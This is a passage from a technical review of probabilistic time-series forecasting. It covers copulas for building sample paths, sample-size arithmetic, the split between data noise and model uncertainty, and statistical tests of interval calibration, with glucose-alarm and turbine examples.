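The copula makes no difference to the median but a large difference in the tails, where stock-outs occur. The network trained on totals was about as accurate, but in 8.9% of cases it forecast a lower total for a longer period than for a shorter period inside it. This can't happen when totals are added up along sample paths. Training the copula involves inverting the matrix, which can become unstable when there are many steps, so Wen and Torkkola restrict the correlations that the network can output.

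Dependence between steps fades in the extremes under any Gaussian copula, even one with learned correlations. With a correlation of 0.8, if one step is in its lowest tenth, the next step is in its lowest tenth 56% of the time. The figure is 38% for the lowest hundredth and 26% for the lowest thousandth. For any correlation below 1, it falls towards zero further into the tail. Real extremes often persist, for example when a cooling pump fails and stays failed. In such cases a Gaussian copula would scatter the extreme steps over too many paths, which overstates the number of hours with a crossing and understates how long each crossing lasts.

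TACTiS, a model from 2022, avoids the Gaussian assumption by using a transformer to learn the copula. It generates ranks one at a time, each from a histogram between 0 and 1 that depends on the earlier ranks, so it can represent strong dependence in the tails if the training data contain it. *TACTiS-2* (Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a network learns flexible per-step distributions and a flexible copula at the same time, infinitely many solutions with an invalid copula fit the data perfectly. In these solutions the ranks are not uniform, so the sampled paths don't match the per-step intervals that the network outputs.

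The original TACTiS prevents this by training over random orderings of the variables, but d variables have d! orderings, and one common electricity benchmark has 8,880 variables. TACTiS-2 first learns the per-step distributions as if all variables were independent, then freezes them and learns the copula. Ashok and colleagues prove that this gives a valid copula for continuous variables if the networks are flexible enough. On real forecasting data, TACTiS-2 fitted held-out series better than the original and took less computation to train.

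The second stage resembles adding a learned copula to a finished quantile model, but the proof assumes that the first stage found the right per-step distributions. If the frozen model's intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes land at ranks near 0 and 1, and a flexible copula trained on those ranks will learn the model's calibration errors along with the dependence between steps.

Much current research on learned copulas concerns dependence between variables. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) describes a copula for several variables a single step ahead. Besher and colleagues list a Bayesian model whose Gaussian copula changes over time, which could help when conditions shift. Baron and colleagues trained much smaller networks to predict ρ from recent values. The best one improved the modeled dependence on three of four M3 datasets. It was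 trained on one model's forecasts but often helped with other models' forecasts too.

### Rebuilt and native paths on the same benchmark

The 94 tasks that Yao and colleagues used to compare real and shuffled paths form a benchmark called *fps-bench*. It uses six scores: the energy score of the path, the energy score of its step-to-step changes, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the time of the first crossing. It combines them into one number, where 0 means no better than repeating the last season and higher is better.

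Yao and colleagues turned the quantiles of other models into paths with eight kinds of copula. For TimesFM-3, with 32 paths and the better of two treatments of the tails, five of them scored as follows:

| Copula added to TimesFM-3 | Score |
|---|---|
| Lockstep | 0.4741 |
| Independent steps | 0.4918 |
| Ranks from blocks of the history | 0.5257 |
| D-vine, a chain of two-variable copulas | 0.5358 |
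| ρ^\|i − j\|, with ρ from the history | 0.5446 |

The simplest data-based copula did best, and more elaborate correlation patterns scored lower. PathFM-300M, the larger version of the paper's own path generator, scored 0.5458. The 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.010 to 0.013, so the difference is not significant. It was still not significant with 2,000 paths, when the scores were 0.5543 and 0.5486.

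The near-tie hides differences between the six scores:

| Score | PathFM-300M | TimesFM-3 with the history-based copula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy score of changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Variogram score | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| Total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
| Maximum | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| Time of first crossing | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |

The rebuilt paths did better than PathFM on the time of the first crossing, which is close to what an alarm needs, but worse on the maximum. The threshold is the highest value in a recent stretch of history, so the crossing score tests fairly ordinary events rather than rare violations of a fixed safety limit.

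TimesFM-3 also forecasts individual steps more accurately. On fev-bench, the benchmark that supplies the 94 tasks, its quantiles scored 0.4900, compared with 0.4735 for PathFM-300M. A tie on whole paths could therefore mean that PathFM has a better copula, which makes up for its less accurate quantiles.

The earlier shuffling test separates these effects, because Yao and colleagues also paired PathFM's values using the history-based copula. That pairing scored 0.5321, compared with 0.4668 for random pairing and 0.5524 for PathFM's own. The simple copula therefore recovered about three-quarters of the learned dependence's gain over random pairing. The remaining gap of 0.020 is significant, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.027, and PathFM's own pairing was better on all six scores.

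The advantage of native paths is larger when the history is short. With only the last 64 values as input, PathFM-300M scored 0.4343 and TimesFM-3 with the copula 0.4028, a significant gap of 0.032. The gap was 0.012 at 256 steps, 0.013 at 1,024 and 0.007 at 8,192, and of these only the gap at 1,024 was significant. Sixty-four values are too few to estimate ρ well, whereas PathFM learned how paths usually behave from millions of other series. Part of the gap could also come from the quantiles, which get worse with a shorter history and may do so by different amounts in the two models.

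### When a rebuilt path is good enough

The chance of at least one crossing always lies between the largest single-step probability and the sum of all the single-step probabilities, so sometimes the choice of copula doesn't affect the decision. Suppose an alarm should sound when the chance of a low in the next hour exceeds 10%. If one step has a 12% chance, the alarm should sound under any copula, and if the twelve probabilities add up to 6%, it should stay silent. This check takes one line of code and no sampled paths. It works only for events that a single crossing triggers, and it relies on the per-step probabilities being right.

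Between those limits, the history-based copula is a reasonable choice when the series has a long record and steady behaviour and the event is not very rare. It performs far better than assuming independence, and on average it matches the best native generator when its underlying quantiles are better than the generator's. A user who already has a good quantile model for such a series gains little by replacing it.

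Native paths are safer for a new patient or a newly installed machine, where the record is short, and better when the dependence changes with the situation. After a large insulin dose, glucose may fall steadily for an hour, and a ρ estimated from quiet nights doesn't describe that. A thermostat that switches a heater on and off makes high temperatures follow low ones, and a correlation that only decays with the lag can't represent this. A path generator takes the recent history as input and can adapt its dependence to it if its training data included similar situations.

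Rare and sustained events are the hardest case. The probability of three readings in a row below 70 mg/dL depends on how extremes cluster. The Gaussian copula is weakest at modeling this clustering, a short record has few examples of it, and the quantiles may be extrapolations. No score in fps-bench measures such runs directly, so the near-tie on that benchmark is not evidence that rebuilt paths get them right.

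## How many samples are needed, and which uncertainty do they miss?

The share of sampled paths that contain an event is only an estimate of the model's probability for it. If that probability is p and the user draws M independent paths, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / M).

In the earlier glucose example, the chance of a low within the hour was 5.7%. Estimating it from 1,000 sampled paths gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and using 32 paths, as PathFM does on its benchmarks, gives 4.1 points. With 32 paths, an alarm that goes off when the estimate exceeds 10% needs at least four paths to cross the threshold for a low. It would go off in 11% of hours when the true chance is 5.7%, and fail to go off in 27% of hours when the true chance is 15%.

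This sampling noise also makes forecasts look more decisive than they are. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) compares probabilities estimated by counting outcomes in small and large sets of simulated futures. With 10 futures, 90% of the probabilities were between 10% and 60%. With 100, they were between 19% and 41%, which suggests that much of the wider range was noise.

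### Rare events

An event with a 1% chance appears in none of 32 sampled paths 72% of the time (0.99³²), and in none of 100 paths 37% of the time. With 32 paths, the estimated probability is 0 if no path contains the event and at least 3.1% otherwise, so it can't be close to 1%.

The standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p) / (Mp)). Setting this to 0.2 for a 1% event gives

M = 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.2²) = 2,475 paths.

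With about 2,500 sampled paths, the estimated probability of a 1% event falls between 0.8% and 1.2% only about two-thirds of the time. A 0.1% event needs about 25,000 paths for the same relative precision.

### Why small samples give narrow intervals

Intervals estimated from a few sampled paths are too narrow even if the model is perfect. The real outcome then comes from the same distribution as the M sampled values, so it is equally likely to fall in any of the M + 1 gaps around them, including those below the lowest sample and above the highest. With 32 paths, one outcome in 33 (3%) falls below the lowest sample, so that sample is a poor estimate of the 0.01 quantile.

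Common software places the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of M sorted values 0.9 × (M − 1) gaps apart. A nominal 90% interval therefore has an expected coverage of about

0.9 × (M − 1) / (M + 1).

| Paths from a perfect model | Coverage of the 80% interval | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.6% | 79.4% |
| 32 | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| 512 | 79.7% | 89.6% |
| 1,024 | 79.8% | 89.8% |

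Yao and colleagues measured this effect on the 100 tasks of fev-bench. Increasing the number of independent paths from 32 to 1,024 raised the coverage of PathFM's 80% interval by 4 percentage points, close to the 4.7 points in the table. With 512 paths, the 90% interval of the larger PathFM model covered only 86.5% of outcomes. Yao and colleagues suggest better sampling techniques to close the gap. But a perfect model would reach about 89.6% with 512 paths, so roughly three of the missing 3.5 points probably come from the model itself.

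Checking coverage with few samples can make a sampling effect look like a fault in the model. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026), which reconstructs detailed weather maps, used 16 samples and warns that, with so few, 90% is only a reference value for large samples. The effect is not always visible. In tests of *PODiff* (2026), another generator of detailed scientific maps, the 90% interval had a coverage of 89.9% with 50 samples and 90.2% with 200.

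Averages stabilize with far fewer samples than tails do. For weather forecasts several weeks ahead, *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) reports that the average scores levelled off at 20 to 30 samples, while the score for the 0.95 quantile was still improving at 90. The paper does not claim reliable probabilities at the 0.99 quantile.

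### Getting more from fewer paths

*Stratified sampling* spreads the draws evenly over a distribution. To generate M paths, PathFM's software divides the normal distribution of the starting noise into M equally likely bins and takes the median of each. For each future step, it shuffles these M values again and gives one to each path. With four paths, the noise values at each step are always the 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 quantiles of that distribution, so they can't all be low by chance.

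On fev-bench, which scores each step separately, 32 stratified paths did almost as well as 256 independent ones. Stratification helped less on fps-bench, which scores whole paths. With 32 paths, it raised the larger model's score from 0.5341 to 0.5458, still below the 0.5497 from 128 independent paths. The gain is probably smaller because stratification shuffles the noise separately at each step, which balances it within each step but not across combinations of steps.

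*Importance sampling* draws from a distribution q in which the event of interest is common, instead of the model's distribution p, and weights each draw y by p(y)/q(y) to correct for the difference. The estimated probability of the event is the sum of the weights of the draws that contain it, divided by the number of draws, M.

Suppose the model's distribution for one reading is normal with mean 100 mg/dL and standard deviation 15, so the chance of a reading below 65 is about 1%. The software could instead draw from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 65, which puts half the draws below 65. A draw of 60 would count as 0.03 of a low reading, because it is 33 times as likely under this distribution as under the model's. About 70 draws would then estimate the chance of a low reading with a standard error of 20% of its value, compared with about 2,500 draws from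 the model's distribution.

For whole paths, the software has to compute how likely each path is under both distributions. For an autoregressive model, this likelihood is the product of the one-step probabilities. With a generator such as PathFM, the user can shift the starting noise and compute the weights from the noise. The hard part is choosing q. If glucose can reach the limit through a sudden drop or a slow decline, and q almost never produces slow declines, the estimate will usually be too low, and its standard error will not show the problem.

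None of these methods corrects the model. Yao and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts, which for an event probability are

(p_model − p_true)² + p_model(1 − p_model) / M.

If the model gives an event a 1% probability and the true probability is 2%, the model's error is one percentage point. With 100 sampled paths, the standard error from sampling is about the same size. With 10,000 paths, it falls to about 0.1 points, but the model's error is still one point.

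### Sampling outcomes and sampling models

Researchers use "Monte Carlo" for both sampling outcomes and sampling models. Sampling outcomes means drawing many paths from one trained model. The spread of the paths reflects the randomness the model has learned, known as *aleatoric* uncertainty, but does not show whether the model is right. Sampling models means making the same forecast with several versions of a network. The differences between their forecasts reflect doubt about the model, or *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data can reduce.

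*Dropout* switches off a random fraction of a network's internal signals during training to prevent overfitting. One way to get several versions of a network is *Monte Carlo dropout*, which keeps dropout on during forecasting so that each run uses a slightly different network. Another is a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points.

Suppose version θ predicts a mean μ_θ and a standard deviation σ_θ for a reading. The total variance is

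Var(Y) = (average of σ_θ² over the versions) + (variance of μ_θ over the versions).

If σ_θ is 15 mg/dL for every version and the means vary with a standard deviation of 4, the total variance is 225 + 16 = 241, so the total standard deviation is 15.5 and the 90% interval is the central forecast ± 25.5 mg/dL. An interval from the dropout means alone would be ± 6.6 and would contain only about 33% of readings. Running dropout 10,000 times instead of 50 would not help, because the missing variance comes from σ_θ.

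Leaving out the disagreement between versions matters less in this example, since an interval based only on σ_θ would cover 89%. The versions may disagree more in an unfamiliar situation. If their means varied with a standard deviation of 15, that interval would cover only about 76%. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about quantile regression, which captures noise in the data but not doubt about the model. Even after correction on held-out data, intervals from quantile regression can lose coverage when conditions change.

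Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, forecast seven datasets, including weather, electricity consumption and machine vibration. At first, their intervals reflected only the differences between sampled networks. They then trained the networks to also predict the noise level, which improved coverage for every model type. With this change, the nominal 90% intervals covered 87.8% of outcomes with dropout and 84.6% with an ensemble of five networks. A single network that predicted the noise level, with no model sampling, covered 82.6%, so sampling models added only two to five percentage points.

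This mistake still appears in published forecasters. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) runs a network 50 times with dropout and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% prediction interval. That range shows how much the network's central forecast varies between runs but leaves out the randomness of the epidemic.

Sampling several models can also understate uncertainty about the model itself. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested networks that imitate physics simulations, where measurement noise should matter little. Intervals with a 90% coverage target achieved 77.2% with dropout and 52.4% with an ensemble of five networks. Networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal.

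The width of a dropout interval also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. In *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response*, El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) predicted the strain on a subsea pipeline caught by a ship's anchor. An interval of two standard deviations on each side should cover about 95% of the true values. Theirs covered 93.9% at a dropout rate of 0.5 and clearly less at lower rates, although the point forecasts were about equally accurate.

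Path events need both kinds of sampling. The software should pick one version of the network, generate a whole path with it, and then pick another version for the next path. If a network underestimates the effect of an insulin dose, it probably does so at every step. Picking a new version at each step would let these errors partly cancel within a path, so the forecast would understate the uncertainty about totals and long spells.

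### Five methods on jet engines

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to build 95% intervals for turbine gas temperature, using Rolls-Royce engine data. A rise in this temperature can be a sign of wear. The study used 122 engines for training and tuning and six others for testing. Each network estimated the temperature from shaft speeds and pressures at the same moment, so the study tested the intervals but not forecasting.

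- **Fixed width:** one network, with an interval width based on its errors on held-out data.
- **Mean and variance:** a network that outputs both parameters of a normal distribution.
- **Direct bounds:** a network that outputs the two ends of the interval, trained with a penalty for width and for outcomes outside.
- **Dropout:** 50 runs of one network with dropout on.
- **Ensemble:** ten networks trained on the same data from different starting points, which the study calls a bootstrap.

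| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average absolute error | Coverage during takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 94% | 32.2 °C | 6.7 °C | 100% |
| Mean and variance | 96% | 37.1 °C | 6.5 °C | 100% |
| Direct bounds | 98% | 39.7 °C | 7.6 °C | 100% |
| Dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C | 9.1 °C | 53% |
| Ensemble | 35% | 6.8 °C | 6.1 °C | 26% |

The ensemble had the most accurate point estimates and by far the worst intervals. The study includes a noise term in its description of the method but later calls the dropout and ensemble intervals "epistemic-only", and the ensemble's numbers are consistent with the later description. The ensemble's intervals were 6.8 °C wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 °C between networks. Its root-mean-square error was about 7.4 °C, and a normal error of that size falls within ± 3.4 °C about 35% of the time, which matches the observed coverage.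 Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of √(1.7² + 7.4²) = 7.6 °C and an interval about 30 °C wide, close to that of the fixed-width method.

Dropout had the opposite problem on average, with intervals twice as wide as most others, but it covered only 53% of temperatures during takeoff. Someone who looked only at its overall coverage of 96% would have missed this failure. The takeoff figures need some caution, because the overall results can't be an average of those for takeoff, climb and cruise. For example, Dropout's average width of 70.6 °C is larger than its width in any of the three phases. Six test engines are also too few to rank the three methods that came close to 95% coverage.

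### Dropout as a scale

Dropout can still be useful if its spread isn't treated as a prediction interval. In *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation*, Prakash, Jelinek and Atef (2026) estimated current glucose from wrist sensors worn by ten adults with type 1 diabetes, running the network 200 times with dropout for each estimate. The standard deviation across runs averaged about 1.0 mg/dL, while the root mean squared error was 4.72 mg/dL, so a 95% interval taken directly from the spread, about ± 2 mg/dL, would have been far too narrow.

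Instead, they used the dropout spread only to make some intervals wider than others. They divided each error on held-out records by its dropout standard deviation and found the multiple of that standard deviation that 95% of errors stayed within. This is a form of conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors. The intervals covered 95.66% of readings and were 14.71 mg/dL wide on average. They extended roughly seven dropout standard deviations on each side instead of two.

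That test included people whose other records were in the training data. When Prakash and colleagues left one person out of training and calibration at a time, the average interval widened to 51.48 mg/dL and still covered only 90.63%. The held-out records that set the multiple came from the other nine participants, so they could not show how large the errors would be for a new wearer.

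## How are intervals checked against what happened?

The basic check is to take past forecasts and calculate the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. For 90% intervals, the share should be near 90%, but how near depends on the number of forecasts. The standard error comes from the same formula as for sampled paths, with forecasts in place of paths. For 90% coverage and 200 independent forecasts, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points.

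Suppose a glucose forecaster's 90% intervals contain 86% of 200 readings. This is weak evidence of a fault, because perfect intervals would do at least as badly in about 4% of such tests. Most evaluations also run many tests. If the evaluator checked each of the twelve steps of an hour-long forecast on its own 200 independent readings, there would be a 41% chance that at least one step scored 86% or lower, even with perfect intervals.

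In 1995 Paul Kupiec proposed a test of this kind for banks that check their loss limits. With x misses in n forecasts and a promised miss rate p, the statistic is

LR = −2 log [ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ) ].

If 90% intervals miss 28 times in 200 forecasts, Kupiec's likelihood-ratio statistic is 3.2. When the true coverage is 90%, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result is not significant at the 5% level.

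Checking intervals with high nominal coverage takes far more data. Even if a 99% interval is correct, there is a 13% chance of seeing no misses in 200 forecasts (0.99²⁰⁰). If there are no misses in those 200 forecasts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 1.5%. Estimating a 1% miss rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,500 independent forecasts, by the same arithmetic as for sampled paths.

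### Overlapping forecasts and clustered misses

Forecasts that a monitor issues every five minutes are not independent. The reading at 8:00 is the outcome for twelve forecasts, made between 7:00 and 7:55. If glucose drops unexpectedly at 8:00, most of their intervals may miss it, and that one drop is then counted as several misses.

The number of forecasts in an evaluation can be misleading when the forecasts overlap. Adler and colleagues tested models on glucose records from 16 people, using 13,840 forecasts of 64 steps each. A record of 1,686 readings has room for only 26 non-overlapping windows of that length, or 416 for all 16 people. If some people are harder to forecast than others, even 416 overstates the evidence.

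Survey statisticians estimate that if misses within each group of m forecasts have correlation r, n forecasts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Suppose the 200 glucose forecasts came from ten nights, twenty per night, and misses within a night have correlation 0.3. They then carry about as much information as 30 independent forecasts, so the standard error is 5.5 points and coverage of 86% would not be unusual.

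One remedy is to keep only every twelfth forecast. If the forecaster is correct, misses at the same step of non-overlapping forecasts are independent, so Kupiec's test works again, but this discards most of the data. A *block bootstrap* keeps all the data. The evaluator draws blocks of consecutive forecasts at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original, then recomputes the coverage. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of results that estimates the uncertainty, because each block preserves the dependence between its forecasts. Yao and colleagues used blocks as long as the forecast horizon when they compared two generators on a single dataset.

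When the data cover many patients or machines, the evaluator can instead resample whole records, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* does in one of its tests. This *cluster bootstrap* allows any dependence within a record but assumes that records are independent of each other, and it can't be used with only one record.

Misses can also cluster because the forecaster is faulty. A correct forecaster that uses the whole history has a 10% chance of missing one step ahead, whatever happened at the previous step. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test therefore compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Suppose 200 consecutive one-step forecasts include 20 misses, which matches the expected 10%. If ten of those misses came straight after another miss, the miss rate is 50% after a miss and 5.6% after a hit. The likelihood ratio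 is about 25, far above the same threshold of 3.84. The forecaster would still pass Kupiec's test, even though the wearer gets bad forecasts in bursts.

Christoffersen's test uses only neighbouring forecasts. The *dynamic quantile test*, which Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli published in 2004, regresses the misses on several earlier misses and on the predicted quantile, so it can also find patterns that span several forecasts. Consecutive forecasts made twelve steps ahead overlap, which makes misses cluster even when the forecaster is perfect. Both tests therefore need the thinned record or a version that allows for the overlap.

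### Rank histograms and calibration errors

An interval uses only two points of the forecast distribution. To check the whole distribution, the evaluator takes each outcome y and computes F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below y. This is called the *probability integral transform* (PIT). If the forecasts are calibrated, a histogram of many PIT values is flat.

With M sampled values, the evaluator instead finds the outcome's rank among them and plots a *rank histogram* with M + 1 bars. A perfect model gives a flat histogram for any M. A model that outputs deciles gives a histogram with ten bars.

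Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to read the histogram's shape. A U shape means too many outcomes land in the tails, so the intervals are too narrow, and a hump means they are too wide. A slope means the forecasts are biased. If the bars at the low end are tallest, outcomes tend to be lower than forecast. Small samples produce uneven bars by chance. With 200 independent outcomes and ten bars, each bar should contain 20 on average, and anything from about 12 to 28 is ordinary.

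Values that occur repeatedly distort the histogram. Solar panels produce exactly zero at night, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero and every outcome counts as at or below all of them. The usual fix is to give each tied outcome a random position among the forecast values it equals.

The *probabilistic calibration error* summarizes calibration in one number. For each quantile level τ, the evaluator finds the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile and takes its absolute difference from τ, then averages these differences over the levels, usually the nine deciles. Zero is perfect, and 0.5 means every outcome fell on the same side of every quantile. Adler and colleagues loosely treat values below 0.05 as good and consider values above 0.15 much worse.

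Unlike that number, the *centred calibration error* shows whether the intervals are too wide or too narrow, because it keeps the sign. It averages the nominal coverage minus the empirical coverage over several central intervals (20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in Adler and colleagues' version), so a positive value means overconfidence. But errors of opposite sign cancel, and like any coverage count, it can't show whether all the misses are on one side.

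Calibration errors don't measure sharpness, so evaluators also report the *interval width*. Adler and colleagues divide it by the width of the same interval in the recorded values. A forecast that always gives that range scores about 1, and an informative one should score lower.

### Scores that combine calibration and accuracy

Most published comparisons use scores that reward calibration and sharpness together. The *interval score* for a 1 − α interval from L to U is

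(U − L) + (2/α)·max(L − y, 0) + (2/α)·max(y − U, 0).

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to the size of any miss, so lower is better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the reading to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 70 to 125 mg/dL scores 55 if the reading falls inside it and 155 if the reading is 65.

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. *Weighted quantile loss* extends the idea to a whole set of levels: it adds up the doubled pinball losses over levels and steps, then divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. The CRPS covers every level at once and can also be written as

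CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, it reduces to the absolute error.

All three are *proper* scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But a forecaster with smaller errors can score better on average and still be worse calibrated. Suppose forecaster A's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, and forecaster B's are normal with a standard deviation of 10. A states its standard deviation correctly, while B states 6 and is therefore overconfident.

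| Forecaster | Spread of errors | Stated spread | Coverage of 90% interval | Average CRPS | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 90% | 11.3 | 82.5 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 68% | 5.9 | 53.9 |
| B, correct spread | 10 | 10 | 90% | 5.6 | 41.3 |

B does much better on both CRPS and the interval score, even though almost a third of outcomes fall outside its intervals. Correcting B's overconfident spread would improve its CRPS by only about 5%, which could be hard to detect among other differences between models. The interval score is more sensitive to the spread because it uses only the ends of the interval.

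A good quantile loss can hide intervals that are too wide, too. On Adler and colleagues' glucose data, ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had the best weighted quantile loss of seven models (56.3) but the worst calibration error (0.141). TiRex had almost the same loss (56.6) and a calibration error of 0.031. ARIMA's central forecasts were good, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the corresponding intervals in the recorded values.

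The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a sensible way to choose between forecasters, since a forecaster can't improve it by hedging with a constant range. But it can't show whether an interval contains the outcome as often as it should, which requires a separate calibration check.

### What averages hide

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, published in November 2026, orders calibration errors by how much they allow to cancel. For one quantile level τ, let p_h be the probability that the outcome at step h is at or below the predicted quantile. The *pooled error* averages over the H steps before it takes the absolute value:

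| (1/H) Σ_h (p_h − τ) |.

The *error by step* takes the absolute value first:

(1/H) Σ_h | p_h − τ |.

The pooled error and the error by step are both averaged over the levels. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so the pooled error can't exceed the error by step.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, where glucose moves by a random 5 mg/dL every five minutes, the correct interval widens over the hour. Suppose a forecaster instead uses the central forecast ± 21.2 mg/dL at every step.

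| Minutes ahead | True standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 15 | 8.7 | 99% |
| 30 | 12.2 | 92% |
| 45 | 15.0 | 84% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 78% |
| All twelve steps pooled | – | 90% |

The pooled coverage is right, but coverage at a typical step is off by about 7 percentage points. Forecasts for the end of the hour give the wearer the most time to act, yet 11% of readings at that step fall below the interval instead of 5%.

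The same cancellation occurs in real forecasts. In the paper, one model's 48-hour forecasts of hourly traffic speeds had a pooled error of only 0.008, but their average error by step was 0.098. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points. Someone planning for a particular hour would have faced the full error at that hour.

The next measure, the *quantile-conditioned error*, also groups forecasts by their predicted value. Among all forecasts whose 0.1 quantile is near 70 mg/dL, 10% of readings should fall below that quantile, and the same should hold for those near 90. Suppose 900 of 1,000 forecasts have a 0.1 quantile well above 70, and 8% of their readings fall below it. The other 100 have a 0.1 quantile close to 70, and 28% of their readings fall below it. In total, 72 + 28 = 100 readings fall below the quantile, which is 10%. Every earlier error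 measure is therefore zero at the 0.1 level, even though the forecasts most likely to set off an alarm understate the risk almost threefold. The quantile-conditioned error weights each group's deviation from 10% by its share of the forecasts, which gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036.

The paper found this pattern in a model's forecasts of air pollution. More than a quarter of outcomes fell below the model's 0.1 quantile when it predicted high pollution, but very few did when it predicted low pollution.

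Measuring the conditional error is harder than counting, since predicted quantiles rarely repeat exactly. The paper sorts the forecasts by predicted quantile and fits the non-decreasing curve that comes closest to the record of outcomes below and above it, a method called *isotonic regression*. The method needs no choice of bins, but it has two weaknesses:

- It can miss errors in the other direction, where the share of outcomes below the quantile falls as the quantile rises. In a constructed example, the true error is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.
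- It finds some pattern even in pure noise. For datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, noise accounted for about two-thirds of the extra error that conditioning appeared to reveal.

To allow for noise, the paper shuffles the complete records of hits and misses among the series 999 times, leaving the predicted quantiles in place, and recomputes the error each time. If an effect is real, the original error should stand out from the shuffled ones. In simulations with 40 series of ten windows each, the test raised false alarms at about the intended 5% rate. It detected a real fault almost every time when the errors at neighbouring steps were weakly or moderately correlated, but only 48% of the time when the correlation was 0.9. Glucose readings five minutes apart are at least that strongly correlated, so finding no fault is weak evidence that there is none.

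Even when the conditional error is zero, this check can miss differences between situations with the same predicted deciles. In the earlier example, it puts the quiet evening and the evening after a large insulin dose in the same group.

### Checking whole paths

None of these measures depends on how the steps relate to each other, so forecasts of a whole hour need their own checks. The most direct is *simultaneous coverage*, the share of hours in which all twelve readings stayed inside the band. Each hour counts as one observation, so 200 independent hours give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, although they contain 2,400 readings. The share doesn't show at which step or on which side readings fell outside the band, and a band that is far too wide at most steps can still reach 90%.

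The *energy score* applies the idea behind the CRPS to complete paths. For sampled paths x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴹ⁾ and the real path y, it is

(1/M) Σ_m ‖x⁽ᵐ⁾ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σ_m Σ_k ‖x⁽ᵐ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two paths as points in twelve dimensions. The score is proper, but it responds weakly to wrong dependence. Take two steps, each with a standard normal distribution, that in reality always have the same value. A forecaster that samples them independently has an energy score only 7% worse than that of the perfect forecaster. An energy score can therefore look good because the per-step distributions are good. Steps with a large spread also dominate the distance, so the end of the hour counts for more than the beginning.

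The *variogram score* compares differences between pairs of steps. Yao and colleagues use

(average over pairs s < t) of ( |y_s − y_t|^½ − (1/M) Σ_m |x_s⁽ᵐ⁾ − x_t⁽ᵐ⁾|^½ )².

In the two-step example, this measure is zero for the perfect forecaster and 0.96 for the independent one, so it detects the fault. Because it uses only the sizes of differences, it doesn't change if 30 mg/dL is added to every value of every path, or if all the paths are turned upside down so that each fall becomes a rise. It is therefore useful only alongside a check of the levels.

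A more practical approach is to score the quantity that the decision depends on, as fps-bench does with the total, the maximum and the time of the first crossing. For a low-glucose alarm, these are the lowest reading of the hour and the first step below 70. Each score evaluates only one quantity. A forecast can have the right distribution for the lowest reading but place the lows at the wrong time, and the time of the first crossing doesn't show how long glucose stays low.

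The standard measure for the probability of an event is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For crossing times, Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend an *integrated* version, which averages over all steps k the squared error of the stated probability that the crossing comes after step k. Ignoring rare events barely raises either score. If 2% of hours contain a low, a forecaster that always states 2% has a Brier score of 0.0196, and one that always states zero has a score of 0.0200.

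A *reliability diagram* is more informative here. The evaluator groups hours by stated probability and plots how often the event followed in each group. If the alarm goes off at 10%, the evaluator needs to examine enough hours with stated probabilities around 10%.

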